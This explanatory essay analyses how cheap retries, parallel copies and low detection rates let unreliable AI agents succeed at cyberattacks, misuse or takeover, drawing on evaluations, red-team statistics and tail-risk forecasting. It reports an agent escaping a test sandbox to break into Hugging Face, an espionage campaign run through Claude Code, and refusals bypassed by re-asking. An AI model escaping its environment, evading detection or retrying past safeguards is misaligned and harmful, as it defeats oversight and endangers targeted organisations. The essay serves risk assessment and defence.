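# Cheap retries, parallel copies and attacker–defender asymmetry in AI misuse and takeover

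## What is the claim that unreliable AI can still be dangerous?

An AI agent is an AI model that takes actions with tools over many steps. It might browse websites, run code and send messages, using the result of each action to choose the next. Agents make mistakes, and people who study the risks of AI disagree about how reassuring that is. They worry about misuse, in which people deliberately use AI to cause harm, for example to break into a company's network or to obtain a biological weapon. They also worry about takeover, in which AI systems gain power that people cannot take back. Either would probably require many steps, and some people conclude that an agent that often makes mistakes would fail along the way. The usual reply is that an agent with a low success rate can still be dangerous when attempts are cheap, when many copies can run at once, or when a single success is enough.

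### The objection from unreliability

The objection starts from the way errors compound over many steps. If an agent gets each of a task's n steps right with probability s, errors are independent, and any error ruins the task, the agent completes it with probability s^n. At s = 99%, it completes a ten-step task 90% of the time, a 69-step task just under half the time, and a 1,000-step task about once in 23,000 tries.

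The philosopher Toby Ord proposed a version of this for real agents in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025). He used data from METR, an organisation that tests AI models and summarises their ability as a "time horizon". METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines this as the length of task, measured by how long human experts take, at which an agent should succeed at a given rate, such as 50% or 80%. If an agent runs the same risk of failing in every hour of a task, it has a half-life, like a radioactive element. An agent with a 50% chance of finishing a one-day task would have a 25% chance of finishing a two-day task.

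The data never fitted a constant half-life exactly. It would make an agent's 80% time horizon about a third as long as its 50% horizon, but METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) found it was only a quarter to a sixth as long. In 2026 Ord dropped the hypothesis and concluded that the risk of failure per hour probably declines as a task goes on, which would give agents a better chance at long tasks. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) shows that METR's curves cannot establish this decline. If each task has its own constant risk per hour, high for some and low for others, nearly all the successes on long tasks come from the low-risk ones, so the average curve flattens just as it would if the risk fell during each task. Zhao's reanalysis of repeated runs found tentative evidence that the risk rises within a task for five leading models in one METR release,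 but this depends on assumptions that the data cannot verify, and the results from the later release are unclear.

Other measurements partly support the objection. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) covers 23,392 runs by ten models, several of them well behind today's best. Average success fell from 76% on short tasks to 60% on medium ones. For most of the models, this drop is steeper than independent errors would produce, perhaps because an agent that has gone wrong tends to continue in the same direction. Success then levelled off at 51% on long tasks and 52% on very long ones, whereas compounding errors alone would have kept lowering it.

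Agents are also bad at catching their own mistakes. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, used an AI model to annotate 95 failed runs by teams of agents. The fatal error typically entered about a fifth of the way through. In 72% of the runs the agents had evidence against the error in front of them before the end, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. Something flagged a problem in 31% of runs, and no response ever removed the error. In the example that Wang and colleagues use throughout, an agent in a simulated company has to ask a colleague named Alex Turner a question. It renames its own account "Alex Turner", sends the question to somebody else, and spends its remaining 81 turns waiting for a reply. (Since the sample contains only failures, it cannot show how often agents do recover. A run that recovered would not be in it.)

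Reliability has also improved more slowly than ability. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, running each task five times. The newer models were substantially more accurate but only slightly more reliable overall, on a score that combines consistency between runs, robustness to small changes and how well an agent's confidence tracks its results. Agents that could solve a task often failed it on another run.

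Even on easy questions, the best current models show a gap between succeeding once and succeeding every time. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) contains 544 questions that most people can answer, in families of four close variants. The five best of 18 models got 96% to 98% of the questions right on a single try, but they got all four variants right in an average of only 85.8% of families. Most of that drop is expected, since four independent tries at 97% would all succeed 89% of the time. The questions also overstate how often models fail at easy things, because each family was developed from a question that at least one model had already got wrong. Still, the test uses single questions, with no tools and no opponent. A skeptic about the danger can accept that agents will keep improving and still argue that about the worst task for such a system is an operation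 of several hundred steps, with little chance to rehearse and people trying to stop it.

### The reply: count attempts as well as errors

Kelly and colleagues also scored the same models on the same questions by a looser standard, under which one right answer in four was enough. The five best models all scored 100%.

Engineers who test agents call the two standards pass@k, the probability that at least one of k tries succeeds, and pass^k, the probability that all k succeed. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* gives the example of an agent that succeeds 75% of the time. Over three tries, its pass^k is 42% and its pass@k works out to 98%. Over ten tries, pass^k drops to about 6% and pass@k rises to almost 100%. Anthropic recommends pass@k for tools where one success matters and pass^k for agents that customers rely on.

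The reply to the objection is a claim that attackers live under pass@k. Call one complete try at a harmful goal, from start to success or failure, an attempt. Let p be the probability that a single attempt succeeds and N the number of attempts. Each attempt fails with probability 1 − p. If the attempts are independent, meaning that the outcome of one neither affects nor predicts the outcome of another, all N fail with probability (1 − p)^N. The probability of at least one success is therefore

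1 − (1 − p)^N.

An agent with a success rate of p = 1% has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 independent attempts, and a more than 99% chance in 500. The expected number of successes, Np, is one after 100 attempts and five after 500. This number is the better guide when every additional success does more harm, while the probability of at least one success is the better guide when the first success does all the damage.

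The objection uses the same arithmetic as the reply. A 69-step task with a 1% risk of error at each step has about an even chance of containing an error, just as 69 attempts with a 1% chance of success each have about an even chance of including a success. Compounding over steps determines p, the chance that one attempt succeeds, and repetition determines N, the number of attempts. Someone who fully accepts the objection can therefore accept the reply too, and any disagreement should be about how large p and N are.

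The chance of success depends heavily on the length of the attack. If an attack has about 460 steps and the agent has a 99% chance of getting each one right, p = 1%. Doubling the number of steps lowers p to 0.01%. A hundred attempts then have only a 1% chance of producing a success, and it takes about 10,000 to raise that chance to 63%. The number of attempts needed grows exponentially with the number of steps, so retries can make up for an agent's unreliability on a moderately long attack but help very little on an extremely long one, at least if every failure sends the agent back to the beginning. Small improvements in the agent's reliability can offset the added length. Halving the risk of error per step, from 1% to 0.5%, brings p for the doubled chain back to 1%.

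Independence is also a strong assumption, because repeated runs of the same task tend to have the same outcome. In METR's data, according to figures that Zhao cites, 83% of the sets of runs were all successes or all failures, whereas independence predicts about 60%. If a model lacks a skill that the attack requires, its hundredth attempt will fail for the same reason as its first. However, Rabanser and colleagues found that larger models are often no more consistent than smaller ones, and sometimes less, possibly because they have more ways of approaching a problem. Variation between runs helps an attacker who can try again, even though it is a nuisance for a company that needs consistent results.

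### Three claims in one

People who make this reply often run together three claims that can be true or false separately.

If retries are cheap, an attacker can make more attempts (N) before running out of money, though something else may stop the attacker first.

Running copies of an AI in parallel saves time. If each attempt takes a day, a hundred attempts take a hundred days in sequence but only one day with a hundred copies. The copies may therefore finish before anyone reacts, though running them in parallel does not by itself make success more likely than making the same hundred attempts in sequence.

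The argument claims that the goal requires only one success, which is why the right quantity to calculate is 1 − (1 − p)^N, the probability that at least one of N attempts succeeds.

Being able to retry easily and needing only one success are separate conditions, so showing that one holds does not show that the other does. A burglar needs only one unlocked window, but a failed try can end in arrest. A spammer can send a million messages at once for almost no money, but one reply is hardly worth the trouble, so the spammer cares about the expected number of replies, Np.

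### Why a poor employee might be an adequate attacker

Rabanser and colleagues point out that an agent which succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant but an unacceptable autonomous system. A person can catch an assistant's errors, but when the agent works alone, its employer bears the consequences of every error.

Some hypothetical prices show how far apart the two standards can be. Suppose an agent handles refunds, and each correct refund saves the company $5 while each botched one costs $95 to fix. The company makes money only if the agent succeeds more than 95% of the time. Now suppose an attempt to break into a network costs $10 in computing, and a successful break-in is worth $10,000 to the attacker. The attacker makes money on average at any success rate above 0.1%. An agent that succeeds half the time at either task would lose the company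 an average of $45 per refund, but would be far more reliable than the attacker needs.

The employer also has to find the errors. Running the refund agent five times does not help much if someone has to check which of the five answers is right. An attacker can often skip this step, because trying a stolen password shows whether it works.

*Why AI's current weaknesses help offense first*, a personal essay on AI in security, argues that attackers can tolerate frequent errors and defenders can't. It cites a spying campaign that Anthropic reported in November 2025 and attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group used Anthropic's Claude Code to target about thirty organisations and left 80% to 90% of the work to it. The model sometimes hallucinated login credentials or presented public information as a secret it had extracted. The attackers could discard these false reports, but a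 defender with the same tool would have wasted hours on each one. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI security, applies the same reasoning to defences. He considers a filter that stops 99% of attacks inadequate, because an adversary will look for the remaining 1%.

This argument depends on failures doing the attacker little harm. If a failed break-in leads the police to the attacker or shows the defender which vulnerability to fix, the attacker starts to need a reliable AI, much as an employer does.

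### Misuse, takeover and the conditions they share

In misuse, a person decides whether to try again, pays for the computing and risks getting caught. In a takeover, the AI system itself would make the attempts, and a failed one might lead people to shut it down along with all its copies. So the same formula can apply to both, but the expense and risk of each attempt and the plausible values of N are very different.

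Some incidents fit neither description. Stokel-Walker (2026) reports in *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack* that in July 2026, an agent running on OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment while pursuing a cybersecurity benchmark and broke into Hugging Face, an online hub for AI models and datasets. No one had set out to attack Hugging Face, and the agent was not trying to gain lasting power. The agent broke in even though, according to a commentary in SC Media, most of its roughly 17,000 actions achieved nothing. However, those actions were steps within an attack, so they do not each count as an attempt in the formula.

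For misuse and takeover alike, the reply needs five conditions:

1. The chance of success per attempt is above zero.
2. Attempts differ from one another, or later ones learn from earlier ones.
3. Failures cost the attacker little.
4. The attacker can tell when an attempt has worked.
5. One success is enough.

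## How much do repeated attempts raise the chance of success?

In the formula 1 − (1 − p)^N, every attempt has the same chance p of working. But some networks are much easier to break into than others, and some people are easier to deceive. An average success rate of 1% can therefore describe very different situations, and whether a hundred tries help depends on why the first one failed.

### One average, three different risks

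Suppose an AI agent succeeds in 1% of its attempts, averaged over many targets, and it makes 100 attempts against each target. Suppose also that attempts against the same target are independent.

If every target has p = 1%, each failure is just bad luck, and the agent eventually succeeds against 63% of the targets.

If p instead varies between targets according to a Beta(0.1, 9.9) distribution, the agent succeeds against only 22% of them. Beta distributions are a standard family for modelling unknown probabilities. This one still has an average of 1%, but half of the targets have a success rate below roughly 1 in 16,000, and a few are far easier than average.

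Finally, suppose that 2% of targets have p = 50% and the rest are immune. The agent gets into nearly all of the vulnerable ones within a few tries, and further attempts can't raise the share of targets breached above 2%.

| How p varies between targets | 1 attempt | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts | 10,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every target has p = 1% | 1% | 63% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
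| Beta(0.1, 9.9) | 1% | 22% | 37% | 50% |
| 2% of targets have p = 50%, the rest are immune | 1% | 2% | 2% | 2% |

So the average success rate gives only an upper limit on the risk, because any variation between targets lowers the share that attackers succeed against. With an average of 1% per attempt, 100 attempts per target would succeed against 63% of targets if all were equally vulnerable, but only 1% if every attempt worked on those targets and none worked on the rest.

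The expected number of successes is the same in all three cases, one per target. When most targets are immune, each vulnerable target accounts for about 50 successes, and all but the first are usually worthless.

An attacker who doesn't care which target they breach, such as a thief who would take any company's money, can avoid this problem by moving to a new target after each failure. One attempt at each of 100 randomly chosen targets has a 63% chance of at least one success under all three distributions. This strategy doesn't help a spy who wants one particular ministry's files.

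Moving on to another target also fails if the model lacks a skill that every target requires. An average success rate of 1% might then reflect an observer's uncertainty about the model. For example, the observer might think the model has a 2% chance of having the skill, and would succeed half the time if it did. More attempts or more targets could not then raise the overall chance of success above 2%.

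### Where the power law comes from

Measurements on AI models look most like the Beta case. When models retry a set of problems, the average failure rate often falls as a power law, in proportion to k^(−b), where k is the number of attempts per problem and b is a constant. Independent attempts should instead make failures fall exponentially. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) explains the difference.

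If a model solves a given problem with probability p per attempt, it fails k times in a row with probability (1 − p)^k, which is roughly e^(−pk) for small p. Schaeffer and colleagues checked this using data that other researchers had collected on 128 mathematics problems and 159 harmful requests that chatbots are supposed to refuse. The probability of repeated failure declined exponentially on each problem and each request, and the power law appeared only in the average across them.

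This happens because after k attempts, a model has almost certainly solved every problem with p well above 1/k. After 1,000 attempts, for example, it hardly matters whether a problem's success rate per attempt was 25% or 75%. The remaining failures come mostly from problems with p around 1/k or lower, so the average failure rate depends on how many of those problems there are.

The exact condition concerns the density of success rates near zero. If the density is close to C·p^(b−1) for small p, where b and C are positive constants, then for large k the average failure rate is approximately

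C·Γ(b)·k^(−b),

where Γ is the gamma function (a constant here, since b is fixed). The exponent comes from the share of problems with p below 1/k, which is (C/b)·k^(−b). Schaeffer and colleagues also proved the converse: under mild assumptions, a power law with exponent b can arise only from a density of this shape.

How much an attacker gains from more attempts depends heavily on the exponent b. At b = 1, the density is flat near zero, and doubling the number of attempts halves the failure rate. The Beta(0.1, 9.9) distribution has b = 0.1, so halving the failure rate takes 1,024 times as many attempts.

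Some cases don't meet this condition. Llama 3 8B had a measurable chance of answering every harmful request, and its average failure rate fell faster than any power law. If some targets are immune, the failure rate instead levels off at the fraction that are immune. Schaeffer and colleagues also suspect that power laws are more likely to show up on benchmarks, because designers deliberately include a range of difficulty and researchers take more interest in striking patterns. An exponent measured on exam problems or chatbot requests may therefore be of little use for predicting success against company networks, whose difficulty nobody chose in this way.

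### Predicting many attempts from a few

Testing a model thousands of times on every problem is expensive, so researchers try to extrapolate from fewer attempts. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) fitted a Beta distribution to the items' success rates, using 100 attempts per item, and predicted the success rate at 1,000 attempts with a mean error of 1.66 percentage points. A baseline that used each item's observed success rate directly had a mean error of 12.04 points.

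An earlier approach fitted a straight line to the first part of the curve on logarithmic axes. Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, explain one way this goes wrong. The failure rate can be the sum of a large part that shrinks quickly and a small part that shrinks slowly. A short test mainly measures the first part, but the second determines what happens after many attempts. The Beta model they recommend assumes that each attempt is an independent draw with a fixed chance of success, so its forecast would probably be too low for an attacker who learns from earlier attempts.

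In *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify*, Singh and Singh (2026) prove that, even for fresh draws, n attempts per problem generally cannot determine the success rate beyond n attempts without further assumptions, however many problems are in the test. For example, a problem that a model solves on 0.1% of attempts will produce no successes in 16 attempts about 98% of the time, which makes it look almost the same as an impossible one. Over 1,000 attempts, though, the model would solve it at least once 63% of the time. Using public data with 10,000 attempts per problem, Singh and Singh calculated how uncertain the results would be with only 16. The failure rate at 1,000 attempts was uncertain by a factor of 1.5 in the best of four cases and over 2,600 in the worst.

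In one of those cases, a single problem was much harder than the rest. The model solved it 13 times in 10,000 attempts and solved each of the others more than 20% of the time. A Beta model, which assumes a smooth spread of difficulty, understated the remaining failure rate by a factor of at least 85. The error is small in absolute terms because it concerns one problem out of 127, but it would matter to an attacker whose only target was that problem. In another case, the model failed to solve 87 of 140 programming problems in 10,000 attempts each. These results don't show whether 100,000 attempts would solve most of the 87 or none.

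### Retrying a step instead of the whole task

The calculations so far assume that every failure sends the agent back to the beginning. Often an agent can repeat just the step that failed, which can make success much more likely.

An agent that succeeds at each step of a 32-step task 95% of the time has a 0.95^32, or 19%, chance of completing the whole task. Three tries at the whole task raise this to 48%. If the agent instead gets up to three tries at each step, the chance that all three fail is 0.05³, or 0.0125%, and the agent completes the task 99.6% of the time. Retrying steps also takes less work, about 34 steps on average, compared with about 165 for repeating the whole task until it succeeds.

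Task length is much less of an obstacle when an attacker can save progress and retry each step. If each try at a step fails with probability q, the attacker needs about ln(n/ε)/ln(1/q) tries per step to keep the total risk of failure over n steps below ε. That number grows only logarithmically with n, whereas the number of attempts needed when every failure means starting over grows exponentially. If each try succeeds 95% of the time, seven tries per step are enough to complete a million steps more than 99% of the time. A low success rate on one uninterrupted run may therefore greatly understate what an attacker could achieve by saving progress.

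Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, did something similar with real models. Their task was the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks between three pegs. With 20 disks, it takes just over a million moves. The system handled each move separately, collecting answers from a model until one led the others by a fixed number of votes, and finished without an error.

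With voting, a system doesn't have to notice its own failures, but the correct answer must be more likely than any particular wrong one. Otherwise, extra votes make the wrong answer more likely to win. *LEAD* (Pushkin and Abbé, 2026) found this in a different puzzle, in which two rows of checkers swap places. Most moves were easy, but on a few the models were wrong more than half the time. With voting, GPT-5.2 solved every puzzle of size 14, none of size 15 and 96% of size 16, so whether a puzzle contained a hard move seems to have mattered more than its length. Looking several moves ahead got the model past size 15. *LEAD* also found that different models struggled with largely different moves, which suggests that an attacker could get past some hard steps by switching models.

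An agent that retries steps without voting has to notice when a step fails. Suppose that in the 32-step task it notices only half of its failures, and any unnoticed failure ruins the task. Its chance of success falls from 99.6% to 44%, and allowing more tries per step barely helps. A failed login is obvious, but other failures may be harder to notice.

The agent also has to be able to undo a failed step, or at least repeat it harmlessly. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) examines actions that take effect even though the agent receives an error or a timeout. An agent that simply tries again may then send the same payment twice. Checking the state of the system before retrying made agents more reliable. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that run continuously, found that few systems can reverse outside effects such as payments and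 deletions. An attacker may not care about a duplicate payment, but cannot make a suspicious victim forget a clumsy message or withdraw an alert that has already reached the defender.

Even when a failed step leaves the outside world unchanged, a record of it can remain in the agent's context (the text it is working from). *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) found that models make more mistakes when their context contains their own earlier mistakes, and that letting them reason before they answer reduces this effect. Where the effect persists, a retry will probably go better if the agent first discards the record of its failure.

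### What a run of failures can rule out

People who test AI models for dangerous abilities often have the reverse problem of working out how high p, the chance of success per attempt, could still be after n tests with no successes.

The standard approach is to find the value of p at which n failures in a row would have only a 5% chance of happening. Solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05 gives a 95% upper bound of

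p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n),

which is about 3/n for large n, because −ln 0.05 is very close to 3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. It is common in medicine, where, as *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) recounts, Hanley and Lippman-Hand stressed in 1983 that seeing no complications does not justify concluding that there is no risk.

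If every independent attempt fails, the 95% upper confidence bound on the success rate per attempt is 63% after three attempts, 2.95% after 100 and 0.57% after 520. In *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026), 81.7% of the combinations of prompt and model produced no unsafe answer in three samples. For any one combination, that result is compatible with the model giving an unsafe answer to the prompt more than half the time.

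For an attacker who can retry, the bound is even less reassuring than it looks. If p is 2.95%, the highest value that 100 clean tests leave open, an attacker who makes 100 attempts has a 95% chance of success. To be 95% confident that an attacker with N attempts has at most a 1% chance, a tester needs about 300N clean tests, or 30,000 for an attacker who gets 100 attempts. (This does not mean that the danger is likely to be that high. It's an upper bound, and the true rate may be zero.)

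The tests must also resemble independent draws from the attempts a real attacker would make. In the earlier case, 2% of targets have p = 50% and the rest are immune. A tester who makes 100 attempts against one randomly chosen target will see no successes about 98% of the time. One attempt on each of 100 randomly chosen targets gives about a 63% chance of at least one success. So a test with ten tasks and ten runs of each can provide far less information than 100 independent tests.

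Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how much a test that finds no harmful answers should change someone's mind. A run of 520 prompts with no harmful answers is 77% as likely if the model's rate of harmful answers is 0.1% as it is if the rate is 0.05%, so the result barely favours the lower rate. For 1% against 0.5%, 458 such prompts would shift the odds tenfold towards the lower rate. When the higher rate is below about 1.4 in 100,000, even 100,000 such prompts could not double the odds in favour of a rate half as high.

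Better tests can be more informative than extra ones. Kaur gives a hypothetical procedure that draws out the harm from 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones. If it fails once to draw out the harm, that is as strong evidence of safety as about 4,400 clean prompts in the 0.1% example. This only helps if testers have such a procedure, and it's hard to know how well one works on a danger that nobody has yet seen.

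### Forecasting rare behaviour

Counting only successful attempts leaves out near misses. Two models can both pass a test of 1,000 prompts even though one came much closer to giving a harmful answer. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) used information about near misses to forecast failures too rare to appear in a small test.

For each test query, the researchers measured the probability that the model would produce a given behaviour. They converted each probability p to a score, −log(−log p), and took the ten highest scores. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, suggests that the highest scores should often rise in a nearly straight line with the logarithm of the number of queries. Extending that line predicts how likely the behaviour is on the riskiest query in a much larger set.

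Jones and colleagues used tests of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the risk across 10,000 to 90,000 queries. Their main experiment sent long-outdated Claude models requests for dangerous information about 19 chemical and biological substances. When they forecast from 900 queries to 90,000, the predicted risk of the worst query was within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. Across all the sizes they tried, the forecast was that close 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. The total risk could be high even when no single query was very risky, because many small probabilities add up.

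A factor of ten is a large margin, but an estimate that rough is still useful when the alternative is a test that shows nothing. In most of the experiments, Jones and colleagues also measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, because sampling enough full answers would have taken too much computation, but a model can give the same information in many other words.

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) uses importance sampling to estimate how often a model gives harmful answers. The method samples answers from an altered copy of the model that produces harmful answers more often, then weights each answer by how likely the original model was to give it. It needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than sampling the original directly, and could estimate probabilities of about 1 in 10,000 with 500 samples.

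They also tested this directly by putting each of 313 harmful requests to five small open-weight models (models that anyone can download) 10,000 times. When Llama-3.1-8B gave only its single most likely answer, it answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully. Over 10,000 samples, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them. For the other four models, that figure ranged from 18% to 99.5%. An AI judge decided which answers were harmful, and even rare errors by the judge matter a lot over so many samples. A judge that wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000 would, on average, report at least one harmful answer for 63% of requests that the model never answered harmfully.

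Angell and colleagues also generated 25 ordinary rewordings of each request and found that the estimated risk often shifted by several orders of magnitude. In one example, it went from about one in a million to 19%. An accurate estimate for one fixed prompt can therefore be a poor guide to the risk when a user rephrases the request.

Importance sampling of this kind requires access to the model's internals, and the experiments covered single answers from models that do not reason before replying. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) does not need the altered copy. It repeatedly shifts samples towards partial answers that seem more likely to end in the rare event, though it still uses the model's internal signals. Neither method has been shown to estimate an agent's success rate on a long attack, where one attempt may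 involve hundreds of actions.

More fundamentally, the test set may lack the kind of input that causes the worst failures. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, give the example of a dangerous prompt that occurs once in a hundred million. A test of a million prompts would probably miss it, but ten billion prompts in deployment would include about a hundred. If the model's scores on common prompts reveal little about its score on the rare one, no forecast from the common prompts can work. Schwarzer and Niekum tried the method of Jones and colleagues on real user prompts labelled "toxic", measuring the probability that a reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast for the worst prompts was too low for all eleven models they tested, even though users were not trying to defeat it. Jones and colleagues assume that queries in deployment come from the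 same distribution as those in the test, but an attacker who adapts has good reason to look for the kinds of input that the test left out.

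## What does a failed attempt cost the attacker?

Every failed attempt uses up some of the attacker's computing and time. It may also expose them, by alerting the target or leaving evidence for the police, and it can use up an opportunity, such as a software flaw that the target then repairs. AI has made the computing much cheaper. How much this helps depends on which of these four things was holding the attacker back.

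### Spending per success

If each attempt costs c and succeeds with probability p, an attacker needs 1/p attempts on average to succeed once, and so spends c/p on average. At $10 per attempt and p = 1%, the average is $1,000. *Cost-of-Pass* (Erol, El et al., 2025) uses this ratio to compare models on ordinary tasks, and notes that it becomes infinite when p is zero. No budget helps an attacker whose model cannot do the job at all. An unlucky attacker can also spend far more than the average. At p = 1%, about 5% of attackers would need more than 300 attempts.

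The cost of the attempt that worked can be far below c/p. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) ran Anthropic's model a thousand times on OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. One run found a 27-year-old flaw that lets an attacker crash machines remotely. That run cost under $50, but nobody could have picked it out in advance, so the better estimate of the flaw's price is the cost of all thousand runs, just under $20,000. The runs also produced several dozen other findings, and someone satisfied with any of them would have paid only a few hundred dollars for each.

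Anthropic had less success with remote attacks on the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that many servers use. In several thousand scans, the model found flaws that an attacker could trigger remotely, but the kernel's layered defences kept it from turning any of them into a working remote exploit. It did write exploits that give full control to someone who already has limited access to the machine. The failure of the remote attack doesn't prove that p was zero, but if it was, several thousand more scans wouldn't have produced a working remote exploit either.

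Retrying also becomes more expensive when targets differ in difficulty, because early attempts succeed on the easy ones and leave the hard ones for later. In *The Retry Tax*, Huang (2026) calculated this for a coding agent that made four attempts at each of 500 programming tasks. The first attempt solved 59.7% of them, at $0.70 per solved task. Allowing up to four attempts raised the share to 70.0%, but each extra success cost $3.02 on the second attempt, $6.96 on the third and $10.14 on the fourth. If all tasks had been equally difficult and each attempt had cost the same, the cost per success would have stayed constant, at the cost of one attempt divided by its probability of success. The rising cost gives an attacker with many possible targets another reason to switch to a new one after a failure.

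### How cheap the computing is

In July 2026, the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests AI models, published prices for simulated attacks. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes tests on "The Last Ones", a cyber range, or simulated computer network for measuring attack skills. The full attack requires 32 steps across about 20 machines, which AISI estimates would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Each run could use up to 100 million tokens, the fragments of text that models read and write.

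A full run cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6. With open-weight models, it cost an estimated $46 for GLM-5.2 and $1.19 for DeepSeek V4-Pro. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, while DeepSeek made the least progress of the four. An attacker could run DeepSeek 71 times for the price of one Opus run, but if DeepSeek always gets stuck at the same step, all 71 runs will fail. Ten failed DeepSeek runs would be compatible with any success rate from zero to 26%, and so with a cost per success anywhere from about $5 to infinity.

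AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), then tested Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI was about to release as an open-weight model. CAISI (2026) reports that the model completed the range in one of ten runs, which puts its cost per success at the price of ten runs. That estimate is very rough, because one success in ten is compatible with a true rate between about 0.3% and 45%, or between roughly 2 and 400 runs per success. The range had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alerts, so these prices cover only computing. A better model can change p far more abruptly than a discount changes c. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that two models succeeded in every completed run on AISI's hardest range, while GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in none.

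When people use a model through its developer's website or programming interface, the developer can watch for attacks and close accounts. Once someone has downloaded the weights, AISI explains, they can remove the safeguards, pass on copies and run them on private systems that nobody monitors, and the developer can't take the model back. Training a model to refuse harmful requests still has some effect, but users with the weights can often undo it easily. AISI's testers didn't need to, because when DeepSeek's model occasionally refused a task, they got past the refusal by asking a few more times. However, DeepSeek advertises the $1.19 price for running the model on its own service, where it could in principle ban the attacker. Running the model privately may cost more.

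The price of a given level of AI performance is also falling fast. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) tracked the lowest price of reaching a given score on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games. On average, the price fell by a factor of 13 per year. The decline slowed from a factor of 75 per year just after a model first reached a score to 4.7 per year two years later. If the price of an attack fell at the average rate, a budget that pays for one attempt today would pay for 13 in a year and 169 in two. If each attempt had a 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success would rise from 1% today to 12% in a year and 82% in two.

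None of the five benchmarks measures hacking, and estimates vary a lot between them. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites earlier figures of 24.5 times a year on one set of mathematics problems and 3.23 times on another. The best capabilities may also remain expensive. *Tipping the Scales* (2025) argues that this could favour attackers, because they can spend heavily on one part of a network while defenders can't afford to do the same everywhere.

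More importantly, computing may be only a small part of c. If an attempt takes $10 of computing and $90 of human work, making the computing 13 times cheaper lowers the total from $100 to about $91.

### Succeeding before the defender responds

An attacker may have to stop long before the money runs out. Let d be the detection rate, the probability that a failed attempt is noticed and leads to a response that stops the attacker. Each attempt then has three possible outcomes. It succeeds with probability p, it fails and ends the campaign with probability (1 − p)d, or it fails unnoticed with probability (1 − p)(1 − d), which puts the attacker back where they started. If S is the chance of eventually succeeding,

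S = p + (1 − p)(1 − d)S,

and therefore

S = p/(p + d − pd).

With a success rate of p = 1% per attempt, an attacker has a 17% chance of succeeding before the defender stops them if the detection rate is d = 5%, and a 91% chance if d = 0.1%. These chances don't depend on the cost of computing, so an attacker facing d = 5% still has a 17% chance even if attempts are free. When p and d are both small, the chance depends almost entirely on their ratio, so halving the detection rate helps the attacker about as much as doubling the success rate.

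Current agents may be easy to notice. In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026), an AI attacker was told to work slowly and blend in with normal traffic, but it scanned ports, guessed passwords and set off many alerts, which an AI defender readily picked up. The paper warns that its results probably overstate how well defenders would do against a stealthier attacker.

The formula also assumes that detection permanently ends the campaign. An attacker who can return under a new identity, such as a new account or internet address, gets another 17% chance each time. With 20 identities, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.83^20, or about 98%.

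| Detection rate per failed attempt (d) | Chance of success with 1 identity | With 5 identities | With 20 identities | Average identities needed per success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2% | 10% | 33% | 50.5 |
| 5% | 17% | 60% | 97% | 6.0 |
| 1% | 50% | 97% | over 99.9% | 2.0 |
| 0.1% | 91% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 1.1 |

(All rows assume p = 1%.)

If each identity costs K, the expected spending per success is

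c/p + K(p + d − pd)/p.

Suppose an attempt costs $1, with p = 1% and d = 5%. The attempts cost an average of $100 per success. Identities add about $30 if each costs $5, but about $59,500 if each costs $10,000, in which case they account for almost the entire cost of retrying. A defender who cannot make attempts fail more often can still make it harder for attackers to return, for example by requiring a verified phone number or recognising that two accounts belong to the same person.

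### What a new identity cannot replace

Trying again after being blocked works only if the defender has left the weakness in place. The Golden Gate Institute for AI's *The Cybersecurity Equilibrium* argues that with each attempt, the attacker risks showing the defender how to stop that kind of attack. If one employee reports a scam email, an administrator can write a filter that blocks the rest. A "zero-day", a software flaw that the defenders don't yet know about, can become worthless once they notice someone using it. Attackers hesitate to use such flaws because they are difficult and expensive to find.

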